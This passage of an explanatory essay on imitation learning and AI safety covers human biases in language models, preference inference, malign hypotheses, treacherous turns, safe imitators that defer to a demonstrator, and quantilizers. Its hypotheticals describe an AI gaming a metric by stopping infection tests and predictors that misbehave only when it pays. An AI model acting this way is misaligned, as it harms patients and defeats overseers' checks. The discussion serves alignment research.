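The improvement came mainly from a small share of positions. When the temperature fell, Stockfish's estimate of the 1,000 model's chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often choose reasonable moves but blunder at different moments. Most of them avoid the blunder in any one position, so the most probable move is a decent one.

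The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of 1,500-rated and 2,000-rated players. Stronger players also varied less in their choice of moves, which leaves less for a vote to correct. Zhang and colleagues could measure this variety only in positions that occurred often, mostly in openings and endgames, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

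These experiments are from 2024, and the models were tiny by current standards. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes three ways an imitator can surpass its sources. It can remove their mistakes, as in chess, as long as the mistakes are uncorrelated. It can draw on different specialists for different questions, as long as they mostly keep to their own fields. It can also combine pieces of knowledge that no single source combined, as long as the training data are varied and include enough examples of combining knowledge. The evidence comes from controlled experiments, and none of the three ways involves discovering a skill absent from the data.

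An imitator of hospital managers could therefore become better than any of them at spotting miscopied test results, since managers overlook different results on different days. This would not correct an error the managers share, such as underestimating how long a ward will stay closed. Zhang and colleagues claim only that low temperatures remove errors, and they present no evidence that the method leads to new abstract reasoning.

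### Centaur and the range of human choices

The largest direct attempt to copy human decisions is Centaur, a language model described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and rewrote every experiment as text. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on this text, computing the loss only on the human choices. They tested Centaur partly on people whose choices they had left out of the training.

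Centaur's average loss on those choices was 0.44, against 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. These losses mean that Centaur assigned a probability of about 64 per cent, as a geometric average, to the choice a person made, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them.

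Centaur also reproduced differences between people, including differences in how well they reason. In the two-step task, a player picks one of two spaceships and looks for treasure where it lands. Each spaceship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other's. Some players repeat whichever choice led to treasure. Others consider how they got there, so if a spaceship found treasure only because it flew to the wrong planet, they switch to the one that usually goes there. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play on its own, its games included both strategies and mixtures of the two, in a pattern like the human players'. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critical analysis, treats simple repetition as the inferior strategy and concludes that Centaur replicates the structure of people's suboptimal behaviour.

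In another test, Centaur predicted what other players would do in economic games. It was right 64 per cent of the time when those players were human, and 35 per cent of the time when they were artificial agents with matched statistics. The people in the original study had also struggled to predict the artificial agents. Binz and colleagues counted this similarity as a success because they wanted a model of human thought. Someone who wanted good predictions about machines would count it as a human fault that Centaur had copied.

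*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it includes no mechanism for how people think. A copied mistake does the same harm to the hospital's patients whether or not the model captures cognition. A more important limit is that most of the experiments are short laboratory tasks that little resemble a plan that could hurt thousands of people.

### Biases that appear after pretraining

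After pretraining, developers usually *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions or behaves well as a chatbot. A bias in the finished model might come from the human text used in pretraining or from fine-tuning.

One common way to measure a bias is to ask a model nearly the same question twice. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) wrote 30,000 such tests for 30 biases and ran them on 20 models. For example, a model might say what share of a budget to allocate, then answer again after being asked whether it intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. If the irrelevant figure pulls the answer upwards, the model shows anchoring bias. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means a bias in the usual human direction.

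*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used these tests and others to trace the source of 32 biases. The study fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets, repeating every combination three times with different random starting conditions. It then checked which of the resulting models had similar patterns of bias. On a measure of how well groups separate, with a maximum of 1, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping them by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and grouping them at random scored 0.014. Even the best grouping was loose, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

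On three biases for which Itzhak and colleagues give scores before and after fine-tuning, T5 and OLMo both started close to zero. One of these biases is the tendency to accept a valid argument more readily when its conclusion is believable. After fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 on it and OLMo scored −0.32, so OLMo leaned the opposite way from people. Pretraining seems to have left each model with a disposition that fine-tuning brought out, and the disposition was not always a human one. The results therefore don't show that models simply absorb human biases from human text. The two models also differ in architecture, so the experiment can't show that training text alone caused the difference between them.

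Moral decisions provide a clearer case of models exaggerating a human bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave the same dilemmas to people and to language models, and the models showed a stronger omission bias. The result held in a second study with 474 participants and in a third, with 491, that used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

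Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, a bias the people lacked. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call, so its advice depends on how the question is worded.

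Cheung and colleagues concluded that these biases probably come from fine-tuning models to be chatbots. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had them, while the pretrained version and Centaur did not. The models closest to plain imitation therefore did better on this test. The developers' attempts to make a model behave well apparently made it too ready to recommend doing nothing.

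Later training can also push a model the other way. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports an experiment in which two OpenAI models from 2024 were each asked 1,000 times whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley, so that it kills one person instead of several. GPT-4o said yes 41.5 per cent of the time, while o1-mini, a reasoning model trained heavily with reinforcement learning, said yes 99.2 per cent of the time. Such exact figures need caution, because Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers.

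Models can also pick up a bias during a conversation. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) examined how eight models reasoned after a user wrote something biased. In several of them, the planning fallacy was the only bias that grew by a statistically significant amount, while most others shrank or barely changed. If that carries over to real planning, a manager who is too optimistic about the schedule for a ward closure will tend to get an optimistic answer from the assistant that should be checking it.

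A low score on tests like these doesn't establish good judgment, as Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. They note that language models tend to replicate the most frequent patterns of word use in their training data, and these patterns can be right or wrong.

### Why designers can't simply remove the errors

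The students in Waterloo underestimated how long they would take, but those who expected to take longer generally did. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. A designer would like an imitator to copy the knowledge behind that correlation without the optimism.

To do this from behaviour alone, an AI has to work out what people are trying to achieve and how they fall short of it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour doesn't contain enough information. They model a person as a reward function *R*, which records what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p(R)*, and many different pairs of *p* and *R* produce the same behaviour.

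A hypothetical manager always forecasts 7 days for a deep clean that takes 11. Each row of this table explains her forecasts equally well.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What an AI serving her would write |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate forecast | Thinks through the steps but forgets past delays | 11 days |
| To write "7 days", for its own sake | Without error | 7 days |
| Nothing | Writes "7 days" whatever she wants | Any number |
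| An inaccurate forecast | Acts on the opposite of what she wants, and forgets past delays | A number as wrong as possible |

Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because all four explanations would still fit her behavior even if the AI could predict her perfectly in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume it can. They show that, without further assumptions, any policy the AI adopts could turn out very badly. For some possible set of wants, its loss compared with the best policy would be at least half the worst possible loss.

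When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The explanation in the last row is the sensible one with a minus sign in front of the wants and another in front of the planner. The two signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and they barely lengthen the program. Occam's razor therefore gives almost no reason to conclude that the manager wants accurate forecasts rather than the reverse.

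The two middle rows may be simpler still. A program for either needs little beyond a description of what the manager does, while the sensible explanation also has to include how strong each of her biases is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and a full account of human bias would have to cover thousands of details like that. This part of their argument is a conjecture, supported by examples. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest.

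A pure imitator avoids the problem because it copies the behaviour without inferring its causes. The problem arises when designers want the AI to do what the manager would have done if she had made no mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann did not think their result was a reason for despair. People often agree when they judge one another's aims and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. A few modest assumptions like these might be enough for an AI to infer the rest from data. For example, it could assume that a manager who later calls her forecast a mistake is telling the truth, which would rule out the last three rows of the table. One early attempt they describe began with a model of a person who makes only random errors, then adjusted it to fit someone whose errors are systematic.

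This reply seems right for cases like the manager's forecast, but the designers must still choose the assumptions, and a wrong one can make an AI confident about a disastrous decision. People's accounts of their own values are also an unreliable guide, since even the order of the questions can change their answers.

Designers can sometimes avoid the inference by choosing better examples. In another study, Buehler and colleagues told students to connect relevant past experiences with their predictions, and the optimistic bias disappeared. A system trained on those students' reasoning would learn a method that corrects the error. This works only for errors that somebody has already noticed and knows how to correct.

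Forecasts can also eventually be checked against what happened. The hospital can record when each ward reopens and train its AI on those dates instead of the managers' guesses, although the AI would then no longer be imitating the managers. No such record exists for omission bias. Suppose a manager leaves patients on a contaminated ward because moving them might kill one of them, and three die of infections. She may have misjudged the risks, or she may believe that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent several. Philosophers disagree about whether that belief is an error, and about whether human practice can settle the question. Her decision alone doesn't show whether an AI that "corrected" her would be removing a bias or overriding one of her values.

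## If a machine predicts human plans well, is it reasoning as humans do?

Two AIs can write the same plans as a hospital manager for different reasons. Suppose the laboratory has always decided how many tests to run, so better hygiene was the only way to lower the recorded infection rate. An AI that has learned to look for plans that prevent infections will recommend better hygiene, and so will one that has learned to look for plans that lower the recorded rate. If the hospital then lets its AI order the tests, the second AI will recommend stopping them, though nothing in its earlier plans showed that it would.

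Training on the managers' plans can't distinguish between these two AIs, because both gave those plans the same probabilities and so have the same loss. Predicting human plans well therefore doesn't show that a machine reasons as people do. How much this matters depends on how a practical predictor of people would work, which several researchers debated online in 2016.

### Why a predictor of planners may have to plan

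In that debate Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, relayed an argument by Nate Soares. It starts with the question of why anyone should expect a machine to predict a human planner well. A machine with unlimited computing power could do it as Solomonoff induction would, by finding a physical model of the person and running it. Simulating a brain takes far too much computation, so a practical predictor must use a shortcut.

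One plausible shortcut for predicting a person's plan is to work out what the person wants and then find a good way to get it. Somebody who sees a neighbour load suitcases into a taxi at five in the morning can predict most of the taxi's turns by looking up the fastest route to the airport, without a model of the driver's brain. Similarly, a machine could read a manager's past plans, infer her goal, and use its own planning ability to produce the plan she would probably write.

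Inferring a goal and planning towards it are different abilities, and a machine may be much better at planning. Taylor described a system that is mediocre at inferring goals but plans very well towards whatever goal it infers. It could predict people's plans well throughout training and later produce an excellent plan for the wrong goal, like the plan to stop the tests. Soares concluded that nobody could be confident in such a predictor without some understanding of how its planning works. People who try to describe correct planning run into unsolved problems in decision theory and logical uncertainty, which HRAD was meant to solve. If Soares was right, a designer who chose imitation to avoid needing a theory would still need one.

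Taylor added that a predictor also has to plan its own work. A person who spends two weeks on a hard mathematical question keeps deciding which part to attempt next. A machine predicting her answer will probably break the question into parts too, and if it chooses unhelpful parts it will need a huge amount of computing power. A machine that succeeds is therefore at least as good as she is at choosing what to work on, though it may take quite different steps. The argument is weaker for an answer that takes her a minute, because a machine might predict that by recognising simple patterns. Taylor wasn't completely convinced by the case as a whole and said she was trying to put it in its strongest form.

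### Learning to plan without a designer who understands planning

Another researcher in the discussion had already talked the argument over with Soares and still saw no reason to believe it. The researcher said machine learning would presumably produce predictors of many kinds of system before people understood each kind. Nobody gives a weather predictor special "weather faculties", so the researcher questioned why a predictor of planners would need designed planning faculties. The researcher also thought a model far simpler than a whole brain could predict most of what a person does.

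Centaur, the language model trained on psychology experiments, slightly supports this reply. Its designers didn't program in either of the strategies that people use in the two-step task, but both appeared when the model did the task itself. The task takes only two steps, so the result is weak evidence about plans that take weeks.

Taylor came to agree that a system could learn to plan without anyone understanding how. She thought the more controversial question was whether designers must understand planning to train a *safe* predictor. Predicting the weather may take some primitive planning, such as deciding which clouds are worth simulating in detail, and people already know how to train a system to do that. She didn't expect such simple methods to be enough to predict a person doing original research for more than an hour.

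The other researcher asked whether a safe predictor differed from an accurate one. Taylor answered that a very accurate predictor would be safe, but an only somewhat accurate one could be dangerous. Suppose two AIs each match the hospital's managers on 99 plans in 100. One AI's mismatches are slips, such as the wrong ward number. The other's are well-made plans for lowering the recorded rate by any means. The two AIs are equally accurate, but only the slips are the sort of mistake a nurse would notice and correct. In Taylor's most extreme example, the predictor contains a planner with its own goal, and the planner predicts correctly except when a wrong prediction would serve that goal.

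Paul Christiano agreed with much of this. He thought that predicting an intelligent agent requires something goal-directed inside the predictor, and that building it is as dangerous as building a general AI directly. Finding it through a blind search is worse than building it deliberately, because the designers don't know how it works. But he didn't accept that researchers should therefore start with decision theory. An AI that defers to people can begin with a poor decision theory and end up with a good one, because people can correct it. He called the wrong decision theory a "really mild failure mode", and thought designers who couldn't cope with it had no hope of coping with malignant failures.

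Suppose the hospital's AI reasons badly about what to do when a neighbouring hospital runs the same software. It will mispredict how managers bargain with that hospital, people will see the mismatch, and further training can favour a version that predicts better. But if a predictor makes errors only when they work to its advantage, people get no warning from its past errors. Christiano's reply is a good answer to the claim that imitation needs a finished decision theory, but it doesn't make partly accurate predictors safe, and he didn't claim that it did.

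### Top-level and subsystem reasoning

In 2017 Taylor restated MIRI's concern more generally. *Top-level reasoning* is reasoning that a system does in a way its designers understand. *Subsystem reasoning* is what the top level produces, and by default the designers don't understand how it works. In AlphaGo, the top level includes a search through possible moves and the procedure for training the program on games against itself. The subsystem reasoning is whatever happens inside the trained network that suggests moves. The network may predict some consequences of a move, though nobody programmed it to.

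Taylor's argument concerns *consequentialist reasoning*, which here means choosing actions by predicting their results, over months or years if necessary. It also refers to *pivotal acts*, MIRI's term for actions powerful enough to change the course of AI development decisively. The argument has five steps:

1. The first AI systems capable of pivotal acts will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
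2. The usual way of developing AI will not produce good consequentialist reasoning at the top level.
3. Those systems will therefore do it in a subsystem.
4. Consequentialist reasoning that arises in a subsystem will probably come with a more or less random goal, which will conflict with human interests.
5. The usual way of developing AI will therefore lead to a catastrophe.

An imitator of human planners seems to fit this argument well. Its designers understand the procedure that adjusts its numbers to make human plans more probable, but all of its planning happens in the trained network. Taylor listed Christiano's research as an attempt to make such "messy" systems safe. She had also discussed training in which people supervise the intermediate steps of a system's planning, so that it looks more like planning they understand. Dewey's "learning to reason from humans" has the same aim. It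 would move some reasoning out of the subsystem and into steps people can see, provided that those steps determine the plan.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had led to the restatement of the argument, most doubted the claim that the first powerful systems will reason about consequences in general. AlphaGo reasons in some sense about the consequences of moves but has no conception of consequences in the physical world. Powerful systems might be similarly narrow, although some domains are broad enough for a mistake to cause serious trouble. Taylor was also somewhat sceptical that the first powerful systems will reason so generally, and both saw arguments for and against the claim about the top level.

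The most important question for imitation is whether the subsystem's goal would be random. Cotton-Barratt first thought that training selects for something reasonable. Taylor replied that systems with very different final goals can behave alike, because the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources, are useful for almost any goal. Training on behaviour would then do little to determine the goal. This is less of a problem for an imitator, because its outputs have to match a particular person's in detail. An AI that wanted to fill the hospital with floor polish would first have to write thousands of sensible infection plans. But even a very close match can allow a dangerous difference, as it did with the two AIs that disagreed only about testing.

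In the comments, Soares described his view more narrowly than Taylor had. He did not think people had to understand good consequentialist reasoning to build a highly capable system, and said he would be less worried if they had to. He expected good reasoning to have a short description, and thought people who knew it would be better able to build systems whose planning they could inspect. Another commenter expected a powerful subsystem to be a pile of hacks with no simple description. If so, a theory of correct reasoning might be true and still not help people understand what a trained network is doing.

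### Programs that predict well until misbehaving pays

Solomonoff induction, which predicts by a weighted vote of programs, shows most clearly how a dangerous subsystem could come to control predictions. Suppose one program always predicts the hospital manager correctly. A second program makes identical predictions until the hospital gives the AI control of admissions across the region, then predicts that she will turn away the sick. Researchers call a program like the second a *malign hypothesis*.

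Until the AI gets that control, both programs fit every observation equally well, so more evidence doesn't change their relative weights, which depend only on the programs' lengths. A malign program ten bits longer than the honest one barely affects the prediction, but one three bits shorter has eight times the honest program's weight. If we ignore all other programs, the AI in that second case will give the dangerous plan a probability of 89 per cent when it is first able to do great harm.

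One would expect the malign program to be longer, because it seems to need everything in the honest program plus instructions about when to change. Christiano argued in 2016 that it might not be. Cohen and Hutter, who reject his argument, restate it along these lines:

- A short program could describe a universe with simple laws in which intelligent beings eventually evolve.
- The beings might suspect that predictors elsewhere are running programs like theirs, looking for one whose output matches some data.
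- They could arrange for their universe to output the kind of data that an important predictor would be trying to match, at little cost to themselves.
- If a predictor adopted their universe as its explanation, they could insert well-timed "mistakes" that served their own interests.

The program's author wouldn't have to write any instructions for misbehaving, because the beings would work them out for themselves.

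Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings are unnecessary. To choose what to output, the beings must sample from some range of important worlds. A program that samples from the same range directly would explain the data just as well, and they claim it would be much simpler. If it weren't, they say, people should suspect that their own experiences come from such beings. They also say Christiano meant only that the argument might be correct for the AI that people will actually build.

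Not everyone finds this reply sufficient. Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) started a long discussion with Christiano and the researcher Vanessa Kosoy. A benign program that models the world must also specify where in that world its data come from, which adds to its length. Kosoy came to agree with Christiano that a malign hypothesis could avoid much of this added length, since it explains why the AI is in a position worth attacking. She proposed weighting programs differently to remove this advantage. Christiano was wary, because an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the weighting.

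The dispute is about the lengths of programs that nobody can write down, in a method that no computer can run. Real training adjusts one network and does not consider every possible program, so neither side's estimate is a good basis for firm conclusions. But the underlying problem can arise without beings in another universe, or even deception. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (Demski, 2021) applies the term "treacherous turn" to any system that seems to do well in training and then competently pursues unwanted goals after deployment, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. The AI that learned to lower the recorded infection rate would fit this definition once it took over the tests.

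Cohen and Hutter also answer an argument close to Taylor's point about a predictor that plans its own work. In that argument, which they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the part of the system that decides what to compute next aims to predict accurately. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with control of the world's resources, so this part would try to take control. They reply that its decisions have only ever affected a computation inside the machine. The simplest account of those decisions' effects ends with that computation, so the part would have no reason to consider effects on the outside world. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that the system would take over to improve its predictions, but it doesn't address Taylor's worry that the predictor could output a plan for the wrong goal and people would carry it out.

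### How small copying errors compound

An imitator can also go wrong without any hidden goal, because one mistake may lead to situations that its examples don't cover. Suppose the hospital's AI sends a nurse to the wrong ward. The managers' records include few days that began with a nurse in the wrong place, so the AI is now more likely to make a second mistake, which may take it even further from the situations in the records.

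*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) summarises a 2010 result by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell. If a system errs with probability ε at each step, measured in the situations that the demonstrator meets, its total error over a task of *T* steps is at most ε*T*². One factor of *T* comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that the mistake can spoil.

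Suppose each wrong step counts as 1, ε is 0.001 and *T* is 1,000. The bound is then 0.001 × 1,000², or 1,000, which is vacuous because a task of 1,000 steps can't contain more than 1,000 wrong ones. If the system recovers from each mistake immediately, the bound is ε*T*, or 1. The table compares these bounds with a simple worst case in which the first mistake makes every later step wrong.

| Steps in the task | Bound without recovery, ε*T*² | Average wrong steps if the first mistake spoils the rest | Bound with immediate recovery, ε*T* |
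|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 makes the worst case nearly 90 times as bad. An AI can therefore look almost perfect in an hour-long test and fail badly in a month-long job, even if its error rate stays the same.

The square in the formula comes from damage that keeps accumulating. If a mistake can do only a fixed amount of harm, however long the task goes on, the expected harm is at most ε*T* times that amount. Safety depends on whether people can undo a mistake. The hospital can reopen a ward that it closed unnecessarily, but it can't bring back a patient who died at home.

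Training can also make recovery more likely. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The hospital first trains its AI on the managers' records, then records the situations the AI gets into as it works. A manager says what she would have done in each, including those that arose from the AI's own mistakes. The hospital adds her answers to the examples, retrains the AI, and repeats the process. The AI then has examples of what to do when a nurse is on the wrong ward, so one mistake is less likely to lead to another. Ross and Bagnell had already reduced their bound to ε*T* in 2010 with a better training method, as long as the environment made approximate recovery possible.

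DAgger's guarantee assumes that the system can practise repeatedly in identical copies of its environment, and that there is a limit to how large any single loss can be. Cohen and colleagues compare this to a driving program that gets a new car after every crash. Nobody can restart a region's hospitals after an AI has mismanaged them. A simulator allows restarts, but it might leave out whatever would cause the failure in real hospitals.

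### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen and colleagues looked for a guarantee for an imitator that never gets to start over. Their system uses many models of the demonstrator, each of which gives a probability to every action she might take. A model's weight depends on how plausible it was at the start and how well it has predicted her actions since. Only the demonstrator's own actions change the weights, so the imitator's actions never count as evidence about her.

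At each step the system does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the leading ones. A model stays in this group if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any leading model gives to that action. It takes the action on its own with exactly that probability.
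3. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability that is left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the hospital's AI has three leading models of its manager.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve hygiene | 90% | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Close a ward | 10% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Stop testing | 0% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
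| Ask the manager | | | | 15% |

The AI never stops the tests on its own here, because two of its models predict that the manager wouldn't. If model A is correct, the AI is also no more likely to choose any other action without asking than she is to choose it. The AI acts alone only to the extent that all its leading models predict she might do the same.

This deals with a malign model without requiring anyone to understand how it or the honest model plans. Following the malign model does no harm while its predictions match the honest model's. As soon as it recommends something the honest model rules out, the models disagree and the AI asks. If the malign model gave probability 1 to the manager stopping the tests and she keeps them, its weight falls to zero.

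Cohen and colleagues prove several things about this method. Let *w* be the weight that the correct model had at the start. The chance that this model always stays among the leading ones is at least 1 − α/*w*, so the designers should set α far below *w*. The AI also asks less and less often. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |*A*| is the number of possible actions, then the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

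|*A*| α<sup>−3</sup> (24/*w* + 12).

The sum is finite, so θ must shrink, but the AI never has to stop asking questions. For example, if the probability of asking fell as 1 divided by the square root of the number of steps so far, its cubes would add up to about 2.6. The AI would still ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and keep asking after that.

In their main safety theorem, Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event becomes extremely unlikely when the demonstrator acts throughout, it also becomes unlikely when the AI acts. The proof uses the fact that, while the correct model stays among the leading ones, the AI's total probability of taking any action is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's. The extra θ is there because the AI sometimes asks the demonstrator, who may choose an action the AI wouldn't have taken on its own. Multiplying these factors over a whole course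 of events limits how much likelier the AI can make it. The theorem holds however bad the event is, but it requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. A hospital would break this condition if its nurses questioned a manager's strange order but obeyed a computer's.

They also tried the method on an invented travel agency in which an employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The AI had about half a million models of the employee and ran for 32,768 steps. Over 20 runs, it asked her an average of about 487 times per run, roughly 4 per cent of the occasions when a client needed a recommendation, and no client left. The demonstration was small, with simple, unchanging preferences and the correct model among the candidates, so it shows that the method can work but provides little evidence about a real manager.

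### What the guarantee costs

The proven bounds are far weaker than the performance in that example. If every model of the travel agent starts with equal weight, the limit on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10<sup>50</sup>, which no run of 32,768 steps could reach. The theorem about bad events is even weaker. It gives no information over a run of this length unless the event's probability under the demonstrator is below 1 in 10<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is about 27 billion billion. In practice, it offers firm protection against things the demonstrator would never do, but it can't guarantee that a one-in-a-billion disaster stays anywhere near one in a billion. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on the starting weight disappointing and don't know whether anyone could prove a much better bound.

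Cohen and colleagues see a more serious weakness in the requirement that the correct model be among the candidates, which they admit is unrealistic in many cases. A computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They think it plausible that a close approximation would be enough, but they leave that for others to prove. Designers must also estimate the correct model's starting weight to choose α, and Cohen and colleagues can offer no general advice on how.

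An AI with α set to one in a million may have to consult up to a million models of a person before every action, which could take a great deal of computation. Christiano pointed out that efficient learning methods will probably run only one hypothesis most of the time, as a trained network does. With only one model, there are no other predictions to compare it with. Several experimenters have instead used small groups of networks, which need less computation. In one system from 2019, which Cohen and colleagues describe, the imitator handed control to the demonstrator when its networks' predictions differed enough, and this made it more robust. But networks trained on the same records may make the same mistakes, and then their predictions won't differ.

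Cohen and Christiano disagreed most about how many questions the AI would need to ask. If many malign models each misbehave at a different moment, the AI may need a separate question to eliminate each of them. Christiano thought that an honest model might easily take 100 more bits to describe than an effective malign one. There could then be around 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) malign models for every honest one, and no manager could answer that many questions. Cohen guessed that the honest model would be shorter, because a malign model has to compute the honest answer before it can decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

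Cohen also expected malign models to misbehave at the same few moments, since some opportunities are much better than others. The AI could then eliminate many of these models with one question. Christiano answered that a competent malign model would avoid any moment when the AI was likely to ask a question, so Cohen's argument can't show that successful misbehaviour is very unlikely. Neither had a way to count the models.

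Kosoy suggested a version that would need fewer questions, at least when people's choices involve no randomness. Designers first assume a limit on the combined weight of all malign models, say 10 per cent. If models with 70 per cent of the weight predict that the manager will keep testing and models with 30 per cent predict that she will stop, the AI can go ahead without asking, because the malign models have too little weight to have changed the result. If the split is 52 to 48, it asks. Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions when choices are not random, but he still had doubts about the relative weight of malign models.

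The method also needs a person available to answer for as long as the AI is working. Christiano worried that many careful systems might stop and wait at the same time. For example, a new drug-resistant infection would be unfamiliar to the AIs in every hospital, and they could all ask their managers for help on the day the managers were busiest. Waiting for an answer would then cause harm. The answers are also only as good as the manager's judgment, because the theorem compares the AI only with her.

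Within its assumptions, the theorem shows that people can trust a predictor of planners without understanding its planning, which Soares worried was impossible. The AI can use completely opaque models, including malign ones, and its designers need no theory of decisions to limit what those models can do. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* claims this for hidden planners in general, while allowing that they may be hard to eliminate in practice. The AI also keeps learning from the demonstrator as conditions change, so it doesn't rely on the past resembling the future the way a system trained once does.

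But Soares began from the claim that a faithful simulation of a person takes too many resources, and the theorem assumes that one of the candidate models matches the person exactly. If he was right, a practical system would have only approximate models, like Taylor's partly accurate predictors, and they could all be wrong in the same way. Suppose the hospital trains a thousand models on the years when the laboratory decided how many tests to run, and all of them learn that managers want a low recorded rate. When the hospital puts its AI in charge of the tests, all thousand models predict that the manager would stop the testing, so the AI finds no disagreement and doesn't ask her.

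## Can a machine choose the better human plans without losing their safety?

A perfect imitator of the hospital's manager writes plans that are, on average, no better than hers. To get better plans, the hospital can have the imitator write many and pick among them by score. But picking by score led the pure maximiser to stop the tests. A quantilizer also picks by score, but with a limit on how far it can favour any one plan. Jessica Taylor set out the idea in *Quantilizers* (2016), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

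At the hospital, the quantilizer ranks a manager's possible plans by how much each would lower the recorded infection rate. Starting from the top, it adds up the plans' probabilities in the base distribution until the total reaches q, and discards the rest. It then picks one of the remaining plans at random. If managers write one of these plans twice as often as another, the quantilizer is twice as likely to pick it.

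When q is 1, the quantilizer discards no plans and only imitates. As q approaches zero, its choice approaches the best-scoring plan that a manager would ever write. With a good model of the manager, the hospital could approximate q = 0.01 by generating 1,000 plans and picking one at random from the ten that score highest.

An older suggestion was to have the machine accept any plan that is good enough, which economists call satisficing. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues explain in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* why this may not help. If someone asks for at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9 per cent certainty, the first plan the machine considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and it would accept that plan because it meets the target. A hospital AI told to get the recorded rate below 3 per cent could stop the tests, which would make the recorded rate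 zero. A satisficer might also build a maximiser to do its job, which a quantilizer is unlikely to do if people very rarely would.

### The limit on expected harm

Write *p(a)* for the probability that a manager would write plan *a*, and *P(a)* for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Plans in the top fraction have *P(a)* = *p(a)*/q, because the quantilizer keeps their relative frequencies and scales them up until they add to 1. Discarded plans have *P(a)* = 0. A plan on the cut-off falls somewhere between. So for every plan,

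*P(a)* ≤ *p(a)*/q.

Now let *c(a)* be the harm that plan *a* would do, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by *c(a)* and adding up over all plans gives

Σ *P(a)c(a)* ≤ (1/q) Σ *p(a)c(a)*.

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the manager's own plans. At q = 0.1 the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times hers, and at q = 0.01 it is at most a hundred times hers.

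The designers don't need to know what *c* is or have a theory of which plans are bad, because the proof works for every possible list of harms, including harms they never imagined. They do need to know that people's plans rarely do serious harm.

A quantilizer is also the best-scoring method that offers this guarantee. All the harm could lie in a single plan, so a method that satisfies the limit for every possible *c* can't give any plan a probability above *p(a)*/q. To score highest within that cap, a method gives the best plans the maximum probability, working down the ranking until none is left.

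For the hospital, the protection depends on how rare the dangerous plan was to begin with.

| q | Highest chance of a plan that managers write 3 times in 1,000 | Highest chance of a plan that managers write once in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 30% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

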